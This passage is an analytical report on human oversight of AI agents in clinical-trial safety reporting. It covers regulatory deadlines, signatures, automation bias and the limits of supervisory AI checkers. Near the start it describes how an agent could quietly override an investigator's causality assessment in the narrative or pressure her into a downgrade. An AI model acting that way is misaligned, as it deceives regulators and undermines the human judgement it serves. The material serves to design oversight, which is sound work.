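Under the European rule, the sponsor cannot downgrade the investigator's assessment, but Annex III does not prevent the sponsor from suspecting the drug when the investigator does not.

An agent could get around the ban on downgrading by copying the investigator's "reasonable possibility" correctly into the causality field and then ending the narrative with "paracetamol toxicity is the most likely cause". A regulator who reads both would probably take the narrative's conclusion as the considered view. The E2B(R3) format has separate entries for each assessor's opinion, so the sponsor can keep the investigator's words and the physician's under their own names. The agent's suggestion should not appear as a third opinion, because neither law recognises one.

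Pressure on the investigator would be harder to see in the final report. If the agent asked her, "Given the paracetamol use, do you still suspect the study drug?" and she changed her answer, the sponsor would have obtained a downgrade that it could not make itself. Annex III does not prohibit a medical discussion between the sponsor's physician and the investigator, but it is safer for the physician to telephone her and record what they discussed than to let software send the question to every site.

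### Whether a clinician has to sign each report

Neither section 312.32 nor the European regulation's articles and annex on safety reporting expressly require a clinician to sign each safety report. The American rules come closest in their requirements for an IND, the application to start a trial. It must give the names and titles of the people responsible for reviewing and evaluating safety information, according to the copy of the Code on CustomsMobile. A sponsor could hardly list a software product there, but the provision does not require the named person to be a physician or to sign anything when a case comes in.

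Guidance also gives sponsors flexibility. Under E6(R3), sponsors should have medical staff readily available to advise on the trial. The FDA's 2025 guidance lets the sponsor choose which individual or group reviews safety data and decides what to report, as On Biostatistics' *FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025) explains. The sponsor sets out these roles in a safety surveillance plan. The plan appears only in guidance, so it is a recommendation, although the blog calls it mandatory. It would still be a good place to record what the agent may do and who is responsible for it.

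The requirement for a physician's signature comes mostly from custom and from sponsors' own procedures. The National Cancer Institute, for example, requires a signature from the licensed physician who assessed the event. But if a sponsor's written procedure says that a physician signs every report, an inspector can hold the sponsor to it. This remains true after the sponsor introduces an AI agent, unless the sponsor revises the procedure.

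Sponsors also have a practical reason to keep a physician in the review. Someone has to weigh a virus test against a week of paracetamol use and explain the conclusion to an inspector. A sponsor without anyone qualified to do this would find it hard to show that it had made a determination.

### What an electronic signature must show

Part 11 does not add a duty to sign. It sets out what makes an electronic signature equivalent to a handwritten one:

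- The signed record shows the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship (section 11.50).
- The signature stays linked to its record, so that nobody can move it to another document by ordinary means (section 11.70).
- Each signature belongs to one individual, and the company never reassigns it (section 11.100).
- Unless it relies on biometrics, the signature needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and only its owner may use it (section 11.200).

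An agent cannot have its own signature under these rules because it is not an individual, and it cannot use the physician's signature either. Someone who signs several records in one sitting must enter both signature components for the first record and at least one for each later one, so a button that signed 20 drafts at once would be hard to justify.

When an agent wrote the text, it would be misleading to give "authorship" as the meaning of the physician's signature. She should sign for approval, and the system should display what she is approving. For the liver failure, the statement could read: "I have compared this narrative with version 2 of the emergency note and with the investigator's form. In my judgement the event is serious and unexpected, and there is a reasonable possibility that the study drug caused it. An AI agent wrote the first draft." This wording is a suggestion, as Part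 11 does not prescribe any.

By signing, she accepts responsibility for sentences she did not write. Section 11.10(j) requires companies to have policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures, so she could not excuse leaving "viral hepatitis excluded" in the report by saying that the agent wrote it. She does not attest that the tablet caused the liver failure. Under section 312.32, a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, and "reasonable possibility" is a much lower standard than proof of causation.

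In a blinded trial, the physician may also sign a text that differs from the one the regulator receives. In the log, the physician approves draft 2 at 11:40, and an unblinded colleague adds the woman's treatment at 15:10. A physician who stays blinded cannot honestly sign for both versions. The colleague could sign separately for the treatment entry and have authority to stop the report if the woman was on placebo. Ordinary software could then check that nothing else has changed since 11:40. If the agent changed even one medical term while converting the file, the report should go back to the physician.

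### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The common phrase "a human in the loop" doesn't specify what the human does. CIOMS takes three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop helps design the system and monitors it in operation, while the system handles individual cases by itself. A human in command oversees the whole system, including its wider effects, and decides whether and when to use it. CIOMS notes that sources draw the boundaries between these terms differently, so a sponsor that uses one should also state the person's task.

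For the agent in the psoriasis trial, the forms could fit the six steps as follows.

| Step | Form of oversight | The person's task |
|---|---|---|
| Finding events | On the loop for notes the agent does not flag, in the loop for those it does | The investigator judges every flag; a colleague reads a sample of the other notes |
| Coding | In the loop | The safety physician confirms each term against the investigator's words |
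| Querying the site | On the loop for approved questions, in the loop for any other | Staff review approved questions after the agent has sent them and write the rest themselves |
| Drafting | In the loop | The safety physician corrects the narrative against the sources |
| Proposing causality | In the loop | The investigator and the physician each record their own opinion |
| Submitting | In the loop | A named person sends the approved file |

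Someone also has to be in command of all six steps. At the sponsor, this might be the head of drug safety, who could switch the agent off at the Spanish site if it was missing events there. The hospital needs its own person in command because it controls the agent's access to medical records. The other two forms of oversight are still needed, because shutting down the whole system on Tuesday would not stop an error that the agent sent to the FDA on Monday night.

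CIOMS's general rule is that some human oversight is always necessary. If a company leaves people out of both the individual decisions and the monitoring, it should justify that with a risk assessment and put other safeguards in place. CIOMS also gives clinical trial cases and novel substances as examples of high-risk contexts. The psoriasis tablet is a novel substance in a clinical trial, which favours keeping a person in the loop for any step that determines whether a report is sent.

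### When the agent reads on Saturday and the physician on Monday

Human review takes time, and the deadline is counted in calendar days. In the original case, the hospital's agent reads the note on Saturday 17 October, the investigator sends her form on Monday, and the safety physician opens the draft on Thursday. In a variation, the investigator's weekend colleague opens the alert on Saturday night and sends the form at 23:40. The sponsor's agent reads it within minutes, but the safety physician does not see it until nine on Monday and still takes until Thursday to decide. The deadline for the seven-day report depends on which event counts as the sponsor's receipt of the information.

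| Event that starts the seven days | Due date if the form arrives on Monday | Due date if the form arrives on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's agent reads the note | Saturday 24 October | Saturday 24 October |
| The investigator or her colleague learns of the event | Monday 26 October | Saturday 24 October |
| The form reaches the sponsor | Monday 26 October | Saturday 24 October |
| The safety physician opens the case | Thursday 29 October | Monday 26 October |
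| The safety physician decides that it qualifies | Thursday 29 October | Thursday 29 October |

The third row fits American law best. Under section 312.32, the reporting clock starts at the sponsor's "initial receipt of the information", with no mention of a physician. If a form arrives on Saturday night, the clock starts then, whether an agent reads it at once or it sits in an inbox until Monday. If an agent does read it, the agent's log makes the time of arrival hard to dispute.

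Przekop (2023), in *Why Clinical Site Awareness Should Be "Day Zero" For SUSAR Reporting*, argues for the second row. She reasons that investigators and contractors act for the sponsor under contract, so the clock should start when the investigator learns of the event. Otherwise each handover gives the sponsor more time while participants keep taking the drug. Her rule is stricter than the American text but safe to follow. In her unofficial LinkedIn poll, 67% of respondents counted from the site's awareness, 25% from the sponsor's or its contractor's, and 8% from a positive causality decision. The poll suggests that companies' procedures differ, though it can't settle the law. One of her examples is a small sponsor that starts its clock only when its physician returns from holiday and judges the cause. She considers that sponsor out of compliance, and the wording of section 312.32 supports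 her.

The first row depends on who controls the hospital's agent. If the hospital runs it and only hospital staff receive its alerts, the sponsor can reasonably argue that it received nothing on Saturday. That argument is much weaker if the sponsor's contractor hosts the agent or the sponsor's safety mailbox gets a copy of each alert. Przekop notes that under European guidance on marketed drugs, a company is considered aware of what its contractors are aware of. That guidance does not govern trials, but a sponsor should still settle where the alerts go before the first one is sent.

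In its 2021 draft, the FDA also wrote that it expects sponsors to report events that can be interpreted as single cases within fifteen days of initial receipt, because these events obviously meet the criteria. Liver injury is such an event, so in the original case a careful sponsor would aim for Tuesday 3 November rather than Friday 6 November, the deadline counted from the sponsor's decision. If the form had arrived on Saturday, the target would be Sunday 1 November. If the seven-day report is already complete, the draft does not call for a second one.

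Weekend cover would solve most of this. In the Saturday version, 33 hours pass before the physician sees the form, and only two days remain when she decides on Thursday. A deputy on call could have read the form on Sunday morning. The sponsor also needs someone who can submit on a Saturday, because the due date is a Saturday. At the hospital, the person on call needs authority both to read the alert and to send the form.

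If nobody opens the form within two hours, the agent can automatically phone the deputy, and then the deputy's manager, until someone responds. This escalation cannot supply the medical judgement or postpone the deadline. The software should calculate the due date from the earliest event that might have started the reporting clock, display it with the case, and leave it to a person to justify a later date.

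Article 42 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) allows the sponsor to send an incomplete first report where that is necessary to meet the deadline. If the physician does not have time to finish reviewing a full report, it is better to send a short one that the physician has read, with the virus tests marked as pending, than a full one that only the agent has checked.

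### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026 the FDA told a small homeopathic drug company in Michigan that a person must clear whatever its AI agents produce. The warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), also describes insects and filth in the factory and products released without tests for harmful microbes. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. When inspectors pointed out that it had never validated its manufacturing process, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent's output had not included it.

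The FDA wrote that if the company resumed production and used AI for this work, any output or recommendation from an agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that three earlier warning letters had mentioned AI. But DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) identifies this letter as the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties.

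The letter applies manufacturing law to one company and does not bind trial sponsors. Its requirement for human clearance is based on section 211.22, under which a quality control unit approves or rejects specifications and procedures. Section 312.32 does not provide for such a unit. A company can also take a month to review a manufacturing procedure, but it has only days to report a liver failure. Even if the FDA used the same wording for trials, an "authorized human" need not be a doctor.

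The letter is still suggestive because the FDA's drug centre, which oversees most drug trials, issued it. Purolea remained responsible for a legal duty that its agent never mentioned, and by the same reasoning a sponsor would remain responsible for a seven-day deadline that its agent failed to flag. The letter is weak evidence on the harder question of whether a competent sponsor may check only a sample of its agent's work, since Purolea had apparently checked nothing. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not read the letter as a sign that the agency opposes AI.

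### A liver-biopsy tool with a pathologist responsible

Regulators have accepted one AI tool for a medical judgement within trials. AIM-NASH, developed by PathAI, scores fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells and scarring in digital images of liver biopsies from trials for MASH, a fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. The EMA accepted the tool in March 2025, and the FDA accepted it in December 2025. A pathologist reviews the slide along with the tool's scores and remains responsible for the final reading.

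Both sides of the argument about human clearance can cite this decision. It keeps a human in the loop, since a pathologist checks every biopsy. But trials often use the consensus of three pathologists, because experts disagree about these slides. The EMA accepted the tool's readings with verification by only one. Regulators were therefore willing to reduce the number of human readers once they had evidence that one pathologist using the tool gave reliable results.

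A safety agent is harder to validate than AIM-NASH, which uses a fixed model to score one kind of image on an established scale. The pathologist sees the entire slide, so she has all the evidence the tool had. A safety physician who sees only a draft does not have all the agent's evidence, and the missing fact may be in a note that the agent never retrieved. A misread biopsy mainly distorts the trial's results, while a missed case of liver failure can leave other participants taking a dangerous drug. The comparison with AIM-NASH therefore supports an agent that shows a physician its sources, but offers little support for one that reports or dismisses cases alone.

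### Whether a qualified person should clear every report

A physician should clear every report before it is sent, in part because there are so few. A company with a popular marketed drug may receive thousands of reports a week, but a trial the size of the psoriasis study might produce a handful of SUSARs a year. Paying a physician to read each one costs very little compared with the trial, while an error in a report could mislead doctors at every site. The law also requires the judgement of an investigator and a sponsor, so somebody should be able to explain that judgement under questioning. Reviewing only a sample of reports would not ensure this for the other cases.

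Supporters of risk-based checks can answer that a signature is only useful if it improves the report. CIOMS accepts that companies may gradually reduce the number or depth of human checks as evidence of good performance accumulates, and says that "a human expert should not do work that a machine can do well." A physician who has to approve every corrected date and resent file has less time for the woman with liver failure, and may give each approval less thought. Requiring a signature before anything is sent also makes delays more likely, and delays can hurt people too. On this view, the sponsor should measure the errors that get through with and without full review, and have its physicians review the reports where doing so prevents the most harm.

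The argument for full clearance is stronger for first reports of serious cases. There are few of them, a deputy can cover when the reviewer is ill, and a single trial will rarely have enough cases to show that the agent performs well without review. Risk-based checks make more sense for administrative work, such as resending a file that the regulator's database rejected for an empty field. The sponsor has to define "routine" narrowly, because even a single negative hepatitis test in a follow-up report removes a rival explanation and makes the tablet a more likely cause.

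A middle course is to let the agent escalate cases on its own but require a person to dismiss them. The agent could alert the investigator at midnight, move a case to the top of the queue or call the deputy without permission. Only a person could mark a case "not serious", reject a possible causal link or close the file. This lets the agent act quickly when a mistake would waste only a few minutes of someone's time, while a person makes any decision that could hide a death if it were wrong.

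The rule works only if the agent escalates events to a person and cannot send reports itself. Suppose that in one year the psoriasis trial has 40 sites and 120 serious adverse events, of which 6 qualify for a safety report. The agent, set to miss as few qualifying events as possible, recommends reporting 30, including all 6. If it could send those reports itself, 40 investigators would each receive 24 needless reports and, at 15 minutes per report, spend a total of 240 hours reading them. If a physician instead spent an hour reviewing each of the 30 recommendations and 20 minutes on each of the other 90 events, she would need 60 hours a year, or little more than an hour a week.

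Over-reporting does more than add to reading time. NIH tells its investigators that every IND safety report must also go to the ethics committee. WCG's *Safety Reporting Triage* (2026) notes that some sponsors send events on the FDA's reporting form even when the events do not meet the criteria, and WCG treats a report as an IND safety report if the submitter labels it as one. An agent that applied the label too freely would therefore create unnecessary work for the committee, which would have no reason to question it. In Europe, each potential SUSAR also means unblinding another participant. Sponsors must analyse earlier reports of similar reactions in each new report, so they would have to deal with the needless ones again whenever a real case arrived.

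The FDA has been trying to reduce uninformative reports for years, and RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025) describes this as an aim of the latest guidance. When FDA staff audited 160 expedited reports that sponsors had sent to the agency's cancer office in 2015, they judged only 22 informative. Under the regulation, sponsors must report an event as a suspected reaction "only if" there is evidence of a causal link, so sending everything to be safe would conflict with the rule.

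The ban on an agent dismissing a possible event without human review has a gap, because the agent also dismisses a note by not flagging it. In the earlier test example, 10 of the notes it left unflagged described a serious event. If staff had to confirm every unflagged note, they would reread almost all the notes and the agent would save them little work. The sponsor can apply the ban strictly once a person or the agent has identified a possible event. For unflagged notes, the sponsor has to rely on sampling and on investigators continuing to ask participants at each visit whether they have been ill or in hospital.

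## Keeping human review effective when most cases are routine

Sampling and signatures protect participants only if reviewers still expect to find mistakes, and that expectation is hard to maintain. The safety physician on the psoriasis trial reviews 120 serious adverse events a year. If 5% of the agent's drafts contain an error that matters, she sees six flawed drafts a year, with about 19 sound ones between one and the next. Each sound draft gives her a reason to read the next a little faster. After a year or two, she may be signing drafts that she has opened but not checked.

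On busy days, the reviewer also has less time for each case. If the screen shows the agent's conclusion first, she tends to read the hospital note to confirm it rather than form her own view. And if the agent has written every narrative for two years, she may be out of practice at noticing what is missing from one. Psychologists call the result automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or miss what it fails to flag.

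### Wrong drafts, missed events and ignored flags

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt her. In the liver-failure case, the physician would make a commission error by signing a narrative containing "viral hepatitis excluded" when the file contained the investigator's "tests pending". The investigator would make an omission error if the agent failed to flag the Saturday note and she never opened it. Reading drafts more carefully would prevent the commission error but not the omission error, because a missed event produces no draft.

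The investigator can also fail by trusting the agent too little. In the earlier test on 10,000 notes, only 190 of the agent's 1,170 flags were correct. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 97.5 hours, and because about five in six are false, she gets into the habit of dismissing them. Niklas Norén, a drug-safety researcher, describes this problem in the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*. A simple method for finding duplicate reports can highlight almost every true duplicate along with huge numbers of false ones. Norén says reviewers in his field have grown numb to such lists and missed the real duplicates.

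Suppose the investigator wrongly dismisses 10% of the agent's correct flags. She would then miss 19 of the 190 events the agent found, nearly twice the 10 that the agent missed, and together they would find 171 of the 200. Now suppose the supplier makes the agent more sensitive, so that it finds 196 events but raises 3,000 flags, which take 250 hours to check. If the extra work raises her rate of wrong dismissals to 15%, she and the agent would find about 167 events, down from 171. The dismissal rates are invented, but the example shows why a sponsor shouldn't judge a new version of the agent by its sensitivity alone.

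### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The experiment closest to the safety physician's work is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

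Blinded assessors scored the misled group's diagnostic reasoning at 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The misled group also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

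Only half of the cases contained errors, so if all the harm fell on those, scores there dropped by about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may be help that the misled group didn't receive rather than damage from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

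*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were misled even more often. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for breast images. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
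|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it.

A sponsor can't apply these percentages directly to safety review. A safety physician should be harder to mislead than the Pakistani physicians, because she can open the hospital note and telephone the investigator, while they had about twelve minutes for each fictional patient. But the experiments contained far more errors than a working safety department would see, with wrong advice in half of the misled group's cases and in 30% of the later mammograms. CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones (the "low prevalence effect"), but it cites research on vision, so the size of the effect in reading case narratives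 is uncertain.

The most relevant feature of the mammography experiment is probably that it began with ten correct suggestions. A successful validation gives a sponsor's staff the same reason to trust the agent.

Some evidence from ordinary practice is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish notes written by physicians with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy its output, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong answer. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, it is much easier for reviewers to stay alert when errors are that common than when they see only six bad drafts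 a year.

### Studies of people who review adverse events

*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing safety reviewers directly. Two pairs of trained reviewers, none of them dermatologists, looked for skin reactions to immunotherapy in the records of 160 cancer patients. One pair worked unaided, while the other also saw a language model's yes-or-no answer and the excerpts that supported it. The researchers compared both pairs' findings with a specialist dermatologist's review.

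| Measure | Unaided pair | Pair with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79% | 91% |
| Specificity | 87% | 92% |
| Precision | 76% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers (Cohen's kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The assisted pair did better on every measure, but with only two people in each group, one unusually good reader could account for much of the difference. The assisted reviewers still missed 9% of the patients who had a reaction. Lu and colleagues don't report how often these reviewers accepted a wrong answer from the model, which is what a sponsor most needs to know.

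No published experiment appears to have measured how many known errors safety physicians catch in an agent's drafts. The Bayer study *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* took place in a working drug-safety department, but it examined efficiency. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a very small study of emergency doctors, gives a hint. One of its 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in.

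### Whether reviewers lose their skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors there performed without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers' explanation, quoted in Scientific American, is that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused".

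Zhou is cautious about the result. The study was observational, the before and after patient groups differed in some respects, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six doctors found fewer polyps afterwards and five found more.

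The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A safety physician who uses an agent every day is in the Polish doctors' position. However, finding a polyp on a moving image is a quick visual task, while deciding whether paracetamol or the tablet damaged a liver takes slow reasoning. Neither study shows that skill at this kind of reasoning would fade.

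### Changing what the reviewer sees first

The physician could record her own judgement before the software shows her the agent's. She would read the investigator's form and the hospital note, enter whether the event is serious, unexpected and suspected, and then open the draft. If her answers differ from the agent's and she changes hers, she would give a reason. At ten extra minutes per case, this would take 20 hours a year.

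Having physicians record their judgment before they see the agent's advice is better supported by reasoning than by direct evidence. Neither the Pakistani trial nor the mammography experiment compared physicians who judged first with physicians who saw the advice first. But the staff in the Boston study probably anchored on the agent's suggestions, and an answer recorded beforehand can't be influenced by them. It also gives the sponsor a record of the physician's unaided judgment.

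Judging before seeing the agent's opinion works less well for the investigator, because a flag already reveals that opinion. The hospital could instead mix some unflagged notes into her list without marking which notes were flagged. She would then have to judge each note on its merits, and the hospital would also be checking some of the notes the agent had dismissed.

Showing the source passages should also help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to verify, and a marked passage in the hospital note makes checking easier. The review also reports that an AI's explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The screen should therefore show the full note with the relevant passage marked, and hide the agent's argument about causality until the physician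 asks for it.

The agent chooses the passages, so they won't reveal a fact that it overlooked. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* that summaries by language models can leave out key information and affect how people interpret a safety signal. All four work at the FDA, two of them in its drug-safety offices. Ordinary software could partly compensate by listing every document in the case file that the draft doesn't cite. If the list includes a virus test, the physician can open it and check the result.

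Some products also display the agent's confidence. *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* (Buntz, 2026) describes a tool from eClinical Solutions, a trial-software company, that shows a confidence figure for each conversion of trial data. Staff use the figure to decide how much time to spend on that conversion. This saves time if the figures are reliable, but staff give the least attention to errors the agent is confident about.

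Ratings from other models may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because it saw both cues together, the trial can't separate their effects.

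### Planting known errors

CIOMS suggests putting simulated false positives into a training environment to counter automation bias, though it gives no results for the method. A sponsor could extend the idea to other errors. Staff would take drafts from closed cases and change one thing in each, such as the date of onset, the medical term or the result of a virus test. They should also omit a fact from some drafts. The sponsor would then count how many of these errors reviewers catch.

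Catching 29 out of 29 planted errors supports a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), by the same calculation as for the agent's own test. This test is strict, because even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. With 46 planted errors, the sponsor could allow one miss and still support the 90% rate.

If staff planted an error in one in ten live drafts, the psoriasis trial's 120 events a year would yield 12 results, so collecting 29 would take almost two and a half years. Training sessions are faster and safer, but people read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

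Planting errors in live drafts measures everyday attention better, and might help maintain it by making errors less rare, but the errors could reach a regulator. A sponsor that does this should have software block submission of every altered draft and restore the correct text as soon as the physician signs. The physician would then review and sign the restored version. The sponsor should not plant errors in seven-day cases, since even a short delay could matter.

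Too many planted errors could make reviewers distrust the agent when it is right. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites an experiment in which people lost confidence in an AI after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than humans. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted would at least keep them from blaming the agent for those errors.

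### Second readers, caseload and work without the agent

Double reading is most worthwhile for fatal and life-threatening events and for cases the agent recommends reporting. The agent in the earlier example recommended 30 reports a year, so a second physician who spent an hour on each would add 30 hours of work a year. If each reader independently catches 80% of the wrong drafts, the two together catch 96%. They will catch fewer if a persuasive draft misleads both, so the second reader should start from the hospital note and not see the first reader's answer.

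*PVLens* (2025) used a similar arrangement to evaluate software that extracts side effects from drug labels. Two reviewers independently read each of 97 labels, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The reviewers could also add terms the software had missed, and every review screen should allow this.

The number of cases a person can review well is harder to determine. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation in African primary care, limited each reviewer to six batches of 30 cases to reduce fatigue. A second reviewer scored a random 10% of cases without seeing the first scores. At five minutes per flag, a batch of 30 would take two and a half hours.

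If the 10,000 notes arrived over 30 days, they would produce 39 flags a day, which would take three and a quarter hours to check. Two people could share that work, but one investigator who also sees patients would probably rush. Flags can't wait, because one of them may be a liver failure, so the hospital needs a second reader for busy days. The sponsor also has to count the questions its agent sends to the site. Pamela Tenaerts, chief medical officer of the trial-technology company Medable, told Buntz that if sponsors send queries more efficiently, the bottleneck moves to the hospitals that must answer them.

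Ordinary software can reduce reviewers' workload. Wu and colleagues consider completeness checks and duplicate detection suitable for automation, but think causality still needs expert judgement. A physician who doesn't have to look for empty fields has more time for the virus tests.

The sponsor could also have the physician handle every tenth case, or 12 a year, without the agent, from the hospital note to the finished narrative. The evidence on skill loss is too mixed to show that this is necessary or that 12 cases would be enough. A more practical reason for doing this is that the seven-day deadline will still apply when the agent is unavailable, and new staff who have only edited drafts may never have learned to write one.

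### Authority to stop the agent

A reviewer who can only correct drafts one at a time has no good way to respond to a repeated error. If the physician finds three drafts in a week that say "viral hepatitis excluded" with no test on file, she should be able to stop the agent from drafting without a manager's approval. The investigator needs the same authority over the hospital's agent. Both also need enough staff to do the work without the agents, or they will hesitate to stop them.

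*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends deciding in advance when to suspend a system, such as after it causes a serious error or when its error rate exceeds a fixed threshold. It acknowledges that the evidence it reviewed did not evaluate whether such measures reduce harm. Stopping the agent may not be enough, because earlier cases could contain the same error. If a system has failed to recognise serious events, CIOMS suggests that people review every case the system classified as non-serious until they understand and fix the problem.

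### Whether a second AI can do the checking

In January 2026 the Duke Clinical Research Institute held a think tank on AI in late-stage trials with regulators, companies, health systems and other experts. The summary, *AI in Clinical Development*, accepts that human oversight is necessary but concludes that reviewing every output "is not feasible at scale". It suggests sending people the cases that carry the most risk or uncertainty and using supervisory AI agents to monitor the main agents, though it notes that supervisory agents may make the system more complex and fragile.

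In a trial this size, the physician can review all 120 serious events in about 60 hours a year, so the think tank's argument doesn't apply to safety reports. It does hold for hospital notes, where reading all 10,000 at five minutes each would take 833 hours and leave the agent little to do. The summary also lists document drafting as a low-risk use, which is too lenient for a narrative that helps regulators decide whether a drug damaged someone's liver.

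A supervisory agent is also poor at noticing what a draft leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound version and a version containing one error. The models judged the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of asking, their scores for telling the two versions apart were 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

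The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. If 10 of 100 drafts left out something important, a checker with those rates would flag about four of them and about six of the 90 sound drafts. The other six incomplete drafts would reach the physician unflagged, and she might read them less carefully as a result.

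Specialised tools may narrow the gap. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that looks for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 for a general language model used as a judge. Both clinicians confirmed only 71 of the specialised tool's suggestions, so experts often disagree about which omissions matter.

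It is less clear how well people find omissions. *For the record* and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* both describe them as hard to detect, because the reviewer has to notice something missing. But Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as other errors. If that holds for safety narratives, a physician is a useful check for omissions, the errors an AI judge is most likely to miss.

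The traffic-light trial shows that ratings from other models can improve a physician's decisions, and CIOMS accepts running an independent model alongside the main one. A sensible rule would let a second model send a case to a person or move it up the queue, but never let a clean result replace or shorten the physician's review.

### Looking for events the agent missed

In the test example, the 8,830 unflagged notes contain 10 serious events. Reviewers who look for them by random sampling have to read a very large sample.

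| Unflagged notes read | Time at five minutes each | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | 29% |
| 600 | 50 hours | 51% |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 70% |
| 2,300 | 192 hours | 95% |

A random sample of 300 notes therefore contains no missed events about 71% of the time. Even a sample with none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 86 missed events among the 8,830 notes. If the agent had found 190 events and missed 86, its sensitivity would be only 69%.

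The hospital can improve its chances of finding a missed event by reading the notes most likely to contain one. These could be unflagged notes from participants who went to hospital, had an abnormal liver result, stopped taking the tablet or missed a visit. Suppose 600 notes meet at least one of these criteria and contain 8 of the 10 missed events. A random sample of 300 would take the same 25 hours to read and would include at least one of the eight more than 99% of the time. Reading all 600 would take 50 hours and find all eight if the reader made no mistakes.

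The criteria should come from admission records, laboratory values and visit dates, because relying on the agent's reading of the notes could repeat its mistakes. The other 8,230 notes would still contain two missed events. The hospital should still review a smaller random sample of those notes, since it may reveal a kind of event that nobody thought to target. It should report results from the two samples separately, because the targeted notes are chosen to contain more missed events, and applying their rate to all 8,830 notes would greatly overstate the total.

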